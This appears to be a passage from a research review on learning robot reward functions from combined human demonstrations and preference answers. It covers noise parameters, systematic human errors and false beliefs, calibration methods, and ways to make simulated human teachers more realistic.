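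Agreement was also a poor guide to which answers to keep. A learner that used the 100 first-round pairs with the most agreement scored 0.56 at walking, compared with 0.87 for a learner that used a random 100. The high-agreement learner also did worse at standing, by a smaller margin, but did slightly better at running. People's shared mistakes could produce this pattern, but it could also arise because people agree most about the easiest pairs, which may teach the learner less.

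Metcalf and colleagues defend using simulated answers to develop methods, and their results up to the last round support that. But a developer mostly needs to know whether one method will still beat another when people answer the questions. The study couldn't test this because it ran only one learning method, with two kinds of judge. They also pooled 50 opinions on each pair, whereas the owner of a household robot would supply one.

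### Clips that score well and look wrong

Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, report a more basic disagreement. Their method splits the reward function into a prior part and a learned correction:

$$\hat{r}(s, a) = r^0(s, a) + r'(s, a, r^0(s, a))$$

The prior r⁰ can come from a hand-written rule, a language model or a set of demonstrations. It stays fixed while preference answers train the correction r′. In simulation, a standard preference learner succeeded at pressing a button 16% of the time when the teacher answered 10% of questions wrongly. Adding a prior learned from 50 simulated demonstrations raised the success rate to 47%.

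Accurate answers can also make up for a bad prior. Cao and colleagues reversed the sign of a hand-written prior, so that it penalised the behaviour it should have rewarded. With accurate answers, the learned correction inverted the prior, and the robot still pressed the button every time. In both tests, at least one source had an error that the other did not share.

Five volunteers then replaced the simulated teacher and trained a robot arm to open a window. They answered 400 questions in all, with each clip's total reward displayed above it. In comparisons like the example Cao and colleagues show, most volunteers still preferred the clip with the lower total. A clip can earn a high reward and still look clumsy or roundabout to a viewer.

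As with the certain $100, no positive β_P can represent that majority if the displayed reward is the person's own. But the volunteers may have wanted something other than the displayed reward. The same paper gives the benchmark reward for walking, which rises with speed up to a target and never penalises going faster. When Metcalf and colleagues trained robots on human answers to "walk", one of the robots ran. A benchmark like this can't establish whether the people's answers or the program's were a better guide to walking.

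Cao and colleagues do not report how often the volunteers chose the lower-scoring clip, so it may have been uncommon. The numbers on screen, if anything, would have made people more likely to choose the higher-scoring one. The method still learned faster and succeeded more often than the standard preference learner when it used the volunteers' answers. Its prior in that experiment was a hand-written rule about the distance from hand to object, so the result is not direct evidence about human demonstrations.

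In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026), eight people graded individual clips of simulated robots instead of comparing pairs. They could choose their own scale, and used between 4 and 12 grades. They often gave different grades to clips with nearly the same benchmark reward, which a simulated rater would not do. Yet robots trained on their ratings did only slightly worse than robots trained on simulated ratings.

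The paper's new method, R4, also beat an earlier rating method with both human and simulated raters on a task where an arm reaches for a target. This result tests whether methods rank the same with both kinds of rater, which the comparison of human and simulated answers did not, though it covers only two methods. It may also make the simulation look more realistic than it is, because the participants received guidance about what to reward. On the reaching task, for example, the instructions said that slow, controlled movement was better than fast, unstable movement.

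Kharyal and colleagues explain when such a method should survive imperfect raters. R4 takes one clip from each grade, ranks the clips by predicted reward, and penalises the squared difference between the predicted rank R̂ and the grade c. If people's grades for a clip average μ, the expected penalty is

$$\mathbb{E}[(\hat{R} - c)^2] = (\hat{R} - \mu)^2 + \text{Var}(c)$$

The learner can't affect the second term, so it does best by matching the average grade. It will rank two clips correctly as long as the better one gets the higher average grade, no matter how erratic the individual grades are. A misconception that raters share can reverse the averages, and collecting more ratings doesn't correct that.

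A review of preference-learning methods from 2012 to 2024, cited by Kharyal and colleagues, found that fewer than half had been tested with anyone other than their authors.

### A false belief in every kind of feedback

The strongest evidence that people's mistaken beliefs can affect their comparisons comes from a 2026 experiment with 211 people. In *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, Shaheen, West and Zhang changed what people believed about a task without changing its goal, then checked whether their feedback reflected those beliefs.

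Participants helped a cartoon elf plan routes across a grid full of holes to reach a cookie. The researchers first showed them the ground as either dry grass or ice. They then told half the participants that the ground was stable and the other half that tiles beside a hole were slippery. On slippery ground, the game's model gave each of these tiles a one-in-three chance of sliding the elf into the hole. Participants lost 100 points for a fall and 1 for an ordinary step, so they lost about 33 points on average for each step beside a hole, and a long detour was well worth taking.

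Participants gave feedback by choosing between two routes, dragging points on a proposed route to correct it, and placing obstacles that made the elf stop and plan again. They never saw the elf carry out a plan, so they could not find out whether the message was true. For each kind of feedback, Shaheen and colleagues measured whether the resulting routes were closer to the best routes for slippery ground or for stable ground.

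The message shifted the feedback by about one standard deviation, whether people had first seen grass or ice. The researchers also asked participants how likely the elf was to slip. This rated risk accounted for a little over half of the shift among those who first saw grass and about a third among those who first saw ice. The rest had some other cause. Some people may have given the feedback they thought they were being asked for, although the researchers had worded the message as a description of the ground, not as advice.

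Shaheen and colleagues found no reliable difference in how strongly the message or the rated risk affected the three kinds of feedback. This is evidence against the idea that switching from one kind to another removes the error, though it doesn't prove that the effects were equal.

The experiment did not test whether demonstrations shifted as well. Participants drew a route before they read the message, but the researchers used that route only as a baseline. Participants drew another at the end of the session, but the researchers left it out of the analysis because it always came last. Demonstrations probably did shift, since correcting a route and drawing one require much the same judgement about where it is safe to walk.

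Ghosal and colleagues suggest that someone who predicts outcomes badly can still compare two finished trajectories well. The result here also qualifies that suggestion, because participants compared plans, whose outcomes they had to predict. A viewer who watches the elf walk along the edge and arrive safely can see that it arrived, whatever they believe about slipping. Comparisons should therefore correct a false belief best when they show the outcome, and least when they stop before it, as very short clips often do.

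Showing people outcomes may not be enough to correct their misconceptions. Shaheen and colleagues point out that a worried person can stop the robot from ever trying the route that would prove them wrong. People may also dismiss a safe crossing as luck. Everyday misconceptions may have smaller effects than those in the study, whose manipulation was blunt, since one group read that the ground was safe and the other that it was dangerous.

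### When both sources agree and are wrong

The person with the bad joystick gave demonstrations that conflicted with their answers, a sign that something was wrong with the learner's model. When a person has a false belief about the world, their demonstrations and answers don't conflict, so the problem can't be detected this way.

In the earlier two-route example, the short route is better by 1 under the correct reward A and worse by 1 under reward B. This time the person wrongly believes that the short route is slippery. They demonstrate the wide route three times and choose it in all four comparisons of plans. With both noise parameters at 1, the odds in favour of B are about 1,100 to 1.

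Changing the weights barely helps. If the learner gives the demonstrations less weight by lowering β_D to 0.2, the odds are still 100 to 1 in favor of B. If it gives the answers less weight instead, the odds are 45 to 1. No pair of positive values makes A the more probable reward function, because none of the data favor A. A learner that fitted β_D and β_P to these data would raise both without limit, since B explains all seven choices perfectly, and would infer from the agreement that the person was highly reliable.

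The mistake is to multiply the probabilities as though the seven choices were independent given the reward function, when one belief shaped them all. Suppose the learner instead allows a 20% chance that the person believes the short route is slippery, and assumes that someone with reward A and this belief would choose exactly as someone with reward B does. The data are then at least one-fifth as probable under A as under B. Starting from even odds, the learner can never favour B by more than 5 to 1, however many choices it sees.

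This limit depends on the 20% figure, which the researcher would have to justify. But it shows how little a second source adds when it can share the first one's error. To get past the limit, the learner needs evidence that would differ between the two explanations. It could ask the person how likely a slip is, or show them the robot taking the short route safely and then ask again which route they prefer.

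## Ways to set the weights for a human demonstrator

### Calibration with a known answer

To estimate β_D, the researcher needs calibration tasks with a known reward function, because behaviour alone can't separate β from the scale of the reward. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* suggests, as future work, inferring β_D from the real demonstrations along with the reward function. That would be convenient, but it would still require the calibration tasks.

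A careful calibration can still give a harmful β_D. Suppose a person always takes the wide route when it is better, but when the short route is better, their joystick pushes them onto the wide one 60% of the time. If the researcher tests both kinds of task equally often, the person takes the better route 70% of the time. If the better route's reward is higher by 1, the best-fitting value is β_D = ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

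Now suppose the person gives demonstrations on a new task where the short route is better. Each wide demonstration adds 0.85 to the log-odds for the wrong reward function, and each short one subtracts 0.85. Since 60% are wide, the average demonstration adds 0.17. After twelve wide demonstrations and eight short ones, the odds are 30 to 1 in favour of the wrong reward function.

The researcher already has the data to prevent this, but averaging the two kinds of task hides it. Keeping them apart gives the correct weights:

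| Demonstration | Probability if wide is better | Probability if short is better | Correct change in log-odds for "wide is better" | Change at β_D = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | 1 | 0.6 | +0.51 | +0.85 |
| Short | 0 | 0.4 | Rules it out | −0.85 |

This person often takes the wide route even when it isn't better, so a wide demonstration is weak evidence, and one preference answer at β_P = 1 should cancel about two wide demonstrations. A short demonstration is decisive because the person takes the short route only when it is better. No single β_D can give both weights, but a β_D that depends on which route the person took could. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* varies β from answer to answer in this way and suggests the approach could extend to demonstrations.

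If the learner's model includes the pattern, this person is easier to learn from than someone who makes random errors equally often. With five demonstrations, a learner that uses the table identifies the correct reward function 96% of the time, averaged over the two kinds of task. A learner that uses β_D = 0.85 does so 66% of the time with this person, and 84% of the time with a person who is right 70% of the time on both kinds of task.

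The zero in the table needs caution, because a person who never took the short route in twenty trials where the wide one was better might still take it occasionally. A common safeguard is to add one imaginary trial of each outcome to the counts. With twenty trials of each kind, a demonstration of the short route then counts as 9-to-1 evidence that the short route is better, instead of as proof.

This kind of calibration works best for controller limits, because a joystick pulls the same way whatever the person wants. It works less well for caution, since people may be bolder when a fall only loses them imaginary points. It also describes the person's skill at one moment, so it needs repeating if they improve.

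### Learning one person's errors

Nobody could fill in such a table for every path a robot might take, so Schrum, Hedlund-Botti and colleagues (2022), in *MIND MELD*, trained a neural network to generalise from a few calibration tasks. People watched recordings of a simulated car that was meant to reach an orange ball, and turned a steering wheel to show how the car should have steered. The car didn't respond to the wheel. A planning program calculated the correct steering at each moment.

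The network receives the person's steering from shortly before to shortly after each moment, along with a few numbers that describe the person's style. It predicts the difference between the correct steering angle and the person's own, and the method adds this difference to the person's angle. Schrum and colleagues trained the network on 76 people. They then froze it and, for each of 42 new people, used the calibration tasks to fit only the numbers describing that person's style.

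In an earlier pilot with 34 people, *Improving Robot-Centric Learning from Demonstration via Personalized Embeddings* (Schrum, Hedlund and Gombolay, 2021) found that these numbers correlated with two habits: turning the wheel too far or not far enough, and turning it too early or too late. The correlations had a magnitude of about 0.7 in the pilot and just under 0.5 in the main study, which was weaker but still clear.

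The corrections brought the steering 55% closer to the planner's for the people in the training group and 37.6% closer for the new people. The new people then taught the car a similar task. When the car learned from corrected steering, it reached the goal 2.1 times as often as when it learned from uncorrected steering, and 2.6 times as often as when it copied complete demonstrations. The advantage over uncorrected steering was larger for people who steered late. This is good evidence that a program can learn and undo a delay like the one reaction time causes.

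The method imitates steering and doesn't infer a reward function. Using it for reward learning would be risky because it assumes each task has one correct solution. Schrum and colleagues give the example of a driver who prefers the scenic route. If the planner always takes the fastest route, the network could treat the detour as an error and remove it, along with the evidence of the driver's preference. The method also assumes a person's style stays constant. The 2022 study tested it only in one short session, mostly with students.

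### Modelling the cause of an error

A learner can instead include the cause of the error in its model of the person. Earlier sections described such models for controllers (a smaller choice set), caution (prospect theory), teaching, and practice (reward estimates that improve while β stays fixed). A model of the cause can work better on new tasks than a table of past errors, but only if the researcher picked the right cause.

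A program can't make that choice from behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward function plus a *planner*, which is whatever turns the reward function into behaviour. They prove that every reward function is compatible with every pattern of behaviour, given a suitable planner. Someone who always takes the wide route might:

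- want the short route but have a joystick that pushes them wide
- want the wide route and choose well
- have no preference and take the wide route out of habit
- hate the wide route and always do what they like least

More demonstrations don't help, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the planner and the reward function. A program can build the "chooses well" and "habit" explanations from the behaviour with a few extra instructions, so these are always among the simplest. Reversing both the planner and the reward function also takes only a few extra instructions, so a person's true reward function is about as simple as its opposite.

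*Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026), which estimates rewards and the reliability of many workers together, contains a small example of this reversal. Its model allows β to be negative for workers who tend to pick the worse option. Reversing the sign of every reward and every β leaves the probabilities of all the answers unchanged, so we need an extra assumption to choose between the two sets of signs, such as that most workers are trying to answer well.

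The result depends on using a "reasonable" programming language, and the argument that the true explanation is more complex than the degenerate ones is informal. The conclusion still matters for anyone who combines demonstrations with preferences, because answering a question is also behaviour. When someone's steering and answers disagree, we can't tell from the data which one reflects what they want. Trusting the answers more is a *normative assumption*, the paper's term for a judgement about people's goals or rationality that observation alone can't supply. Calibration also relies on a normative assumption, that people pursue the goal they're given and would make the same errors when pursuing their own.

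Some of these assumptions are much easier to defend than others. A researcher can test a joystick without knowing what the demonstrator wants, and if it can't make tight turns, that is a good reason to give wide turns less weight. No similar test shows whether the demonstrator's caution is a mistake or part of what they want.

### Demonstrations first?

The theorem that demonstrations should come before questions has a short proof. Let D be the demonstrations, q* the answers to questions chosen after seeing them, and q̃ the answers to questions chosen without them. If I measures how much a source reveals about the reward weights w, Bıyık and colleagues reason that

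$$I(w; D, q^*) = I(w; D) + I(w; q^* \mid D) \ge I(w; D) + I(w; \tilde{q} \mid D) = I(w; \tilde{q}, D)$$

The inequality holds for a single question, because a learner that has seen the demonstrations can pick the best question to follow them. It also holds for several questions if the learner plans the whole series perfectly. DemPref instead picks the best next question each time. According to the paper, this shortcut has no guarantee when the learner is maximising information.

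The order can reverse. Suppose a learner has to infer whether a person minds noise and whether they mind spills, starting with even odds on each. It can ask two questions, which the person answers without error. Each question can be about noise, about spills, or an offer of a slow robot that avoids both, which the person accepts if they mind either. If the questions come first, the learner asks about noise and then about spills, which settles both.

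Now suppose a demonstration comes first and reflects each preference correctly 70% of the time. If it suggests that the person minds neither, the learner estimates a 51% chance that they mind at least one. Asking about the slow robot then looks most informative, because the answer is closest to 50/50. But if the person accepts the slow robot, one more question may not settle both preferences. Overall, the learner remains unsure 7.5% of the time.

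That loss is small, and the example is contrived. Collecting demonstrations first is still a sensible default for a person who matches the model, but this order can do more damage when the demonstrations contain systematic errors. Bıyık and colleagues also prove that the learner should stop asking when the penalty for asking the best remaining question exceeds the information it is expected to provide. In the two-route example with even odds and β_P = 1, a question is expected to provide 0.16 bits. After three wide demonstrations at β_D = 1, that falls to 0.03 bits. If the penalty is equivalent to 0.05 bits, the learner stops before asking anything, although the person would have picked the short route three times out of four.

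With β_D = 0.2, the expected information stays at about 0.15 bits, so the learner keeps asking questions. An overestimated β_D can therefore prevent the learner from collecting the evidence that would correct the estimate. Setting a minimum number of questions in advance would be an easy safeguard.

### When the sources conflict

Conflict between the sources is a sign that the model of at least one of them is wrong. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, argue that multiplying the probabilities, as Bayes' rule requires, is a bad response. If each source confidently rules out what the other supports, every reward function ends up with a tiny probability, and rescaling can make an arbitrary one look certain. They want the learner to become less sure of the reward instead.

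In one example, Alice asks an assistant for the shortest flight, but she has usually bought cheap ones. The options are $1 for nine hours, $2 for five hours, $6 for two hours, and $9 for one hour. A sensible assistant would consider the two middle flights as well as the cheapest and the shortest, and check with Alice before booking.

The paper's method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), starts with two reward functions, such as one learned from demonstrations and one from preferences. It simulates a set of behaviour, following the first reward function for a random share of the set and the second for the rest. It then finds the single reward function that best explains the mixture. Repeating this with different shares produces a range of candidates. Krasheninnikov and colleagues prove that following any candidate earns at least as much true reward as following the worse of the two originals.

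A variant, MIRD-IF, also mixes the sources feature by feature. This seems better suited to a bad joystick, which might corrupt the weight on smoothness but not the weight on reaching the goal. In a simulated kitchen, a robot could turn flour into pasta, or into dough and then cake or toast. One source strongly favoured cake, the other toast, and both mildly favoured pasta. With MIRD, the robot made dough, which kept both cake and toast possible. With MIRD-IF, it left the flour alone, because both strong preferences might have been errors.

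Neither version is safer in every case. MIRD keeps whatever the two sources agree on, so it would keep a false belief that affects both. MIRD-IF avoids some of these errors but gives the robot less guidance. The experiments used only this small kitchen and no human feedback. Both versions take finished reward functions as input, so a reward function learned from one answer counts as much as one learned from a hundred unless the researcher adjusts the mixing.

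Small conflicts may also be random noise. One way to check is to compare how well the data fit the best single reward function and a model with separate reward functions for demonstrations and answers. In the two-route example with both noise parameters at 1, three wide demonstrations and answers that favour the short route three to one are 7.4 times as likely under separate reward functions as under the best single one. This is weak evidence of a real conflict, because the more flexible model can never fit worse. With twenty wide demonstrations and twenty answers split in the same proportion, the ratio is about 22,000, which is hard to dismiss as noise.

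### Helping people teach

Another option is to teach the person to make fewer errors. Schrum, Hedlund-Botti and Gombolay (2023) developed *Reciprocal MIND MELD*, a version of their method in which the robot learns how a person demonstrates poorly and then instructs them to do better. If the instructions work, any β_D measured beforehand will be too low.

People also teach badly because they can't see what the robot has already learned. Mirenzi and Admoni (2027), in *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, studied this problem in a system where a person builds two arrangements of objects and marks the better one. A person who knows the goal can build a pair that rules out three quarters of the remaining possibilities, which gives the robot two bits of information. When the robot chooses which pair to ask about, it gets at most one bit on average. But the person's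 pair adds nothing if it shows something the robot has already learned.

The robot can prevent this with an *understanding statement*, in which it shows two arrangements and marks the one it now believes is better. A simple version summarises the robot's average belief. The "ToM-2" version, named after second-order theory of mind, estimates what the person thinks the robot knows and picks the statement that would most correct that impression.

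In simulations, four teachers took turns without seeing each other's lessons. Without statements, they needed about 1.1 rounds per feature to reach a set level of accuracy. ToM-2 statements reduced this to 0.95. Teachers who always knew what the robot knew needed 0.8 rounds, and teaching took 1.6 when the robot chose the questions. The simple statements helped with ten features but not with twenty or more.

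In the study with people, which used nine features, each of 101 participants taught a robot where to put a fork, a knife and a cup, alternating with a simulated co-teacher whose lessons they couldn't see. The robot's final reward estimate was more accurate with ToM-2 statements than with no statements or simple ones, but the effects were small (0.30 and 0.24 standard deviations). Mirenzi and Admoni also measured how much regret people removed in their own turns. People removed more with ToM-2 statements than with no statements, but not significantly more than with simple ones (p = 0.476). Telling people what the robot knows seems to help a little, but the benefit of modelling their beliefs about the robot is less certain.

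The participants arranged objects on a screen, so the study can't show whether statements improve demonstrations made with a joystick. If they do, the learner will also have to interpret omissions differently. Someone who has heard that the robot knows where the cup goes may put it down carelessly in the next demonstration, and a literal learner would treat this as evidence that the cup's position doesn't matter.

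### More realistic simulated people

Researchers will still need simulated people to develop these corrections, but it is not enough to give the simulated person a different β from the one the learner assumes. *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025) generates preference answers with β_P = 20 while its learner assumes 1, but both use the noisy-optimal formula. The simulated person therefore errs only when the options have similar rewards, and is more reliable than the learner expects. Underestimating a person's reliability is usually less harmful than overestimating it.

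Metz and colleagues instead simulated a wider range of feedback: ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions (scores for groups of similar situations) and comparisons between descriptions. They added random noise of comparable size to each. Descriptions were the most robust. Rewards learned from demonstrations initially matched the true reward less closely but changed less as the noise increased. Moderate noise sometimes even improved the trained robot, especially with corrections.

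Combining all six types matched the best single type on one simulated running robot, but did no better than the average type on a walking robot. One version gave more weight to the types whose reward models were more certain. This could make results worse with real people, because a model trained on systematic errors, which are consistent, can be very certain. Using equal noise for every type also ignores one of the main differences between steering a robot and answering a question. Metz and colleagues recommend fitting the noise to measurements of people.

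Using a language model to imitate human errors can make a learning method look more effective than it is. In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou (2026) had real people and GPT-4o, a model from 2024, edit summaries for a particular audience, such as children watching television, while a program tried to learn their style from the edits. After one edit by simulated participants, both learning methods beat a baseline that learned nothing. With 30 real people, one method showed no improvement over the session. The other did improve, but they distrust that result because everyone in that group had simply cut sentences, and they conclude that neither method helped.

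The simulated editors had more extreme and more consistent styles than the people, and never got tired. Their edited summaries for children averaged 157 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 88 for people. The real sample may also have been unusually diligent, since the researchers excluded more than half of those who finished, either for working too fast or for leaving the first summary unchanged. Newer models may imitate people better, but the results also depend on how the researcher sets up the simulation, since the simulated editors rewrote far less once the researchers added a step to check whether a summary needed editing.

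A more informative test would switch on one human difference at a time:

| Difference | Change to the simulated person |
|---|---|
| Controller limits | Reacts a quarter of a second late and moves along one axis at a time |
| Caution | Overweights losses and small risks when choosing |
| Teaching | Earns a bonus for improving an observer's belief |
| Changing skill | Starts with a low β_D that rises, and discovers new routes partway through |
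| False belief | Uses the wrong chance of a slip both to demonstrate and to compare plans |

Each of these simulated people needs a control, a second simulated person who makes only random errors but earns the same average reward. Any difference in what the learner infers from the two then comes from the pattern of the errors rather than the amount of reward lost. The two people who were each right 70% of the time form such a pair.

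The researcher would run several learning methods on every simulated person and check whether the methods' ranking changes. Repeating the control with new random numbers would show how often rankings change by chance. The researcher should test pairs of differences after single ones, because some differences bias the learner in opposite directions. Caution can make a learner overestimate how much a person minds a hazard, while risky teaching can make it underestimate how much they mind, so a method could look accurate with both switched on and fail with either alone.

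Where possible, researchers should set the strength of each difference from human data. A small study with real people could then focus on the methods whose ranking changed in simulation, since relying on the usual simulated demonstrator would lead researchers to pick the wrong method in those cases.
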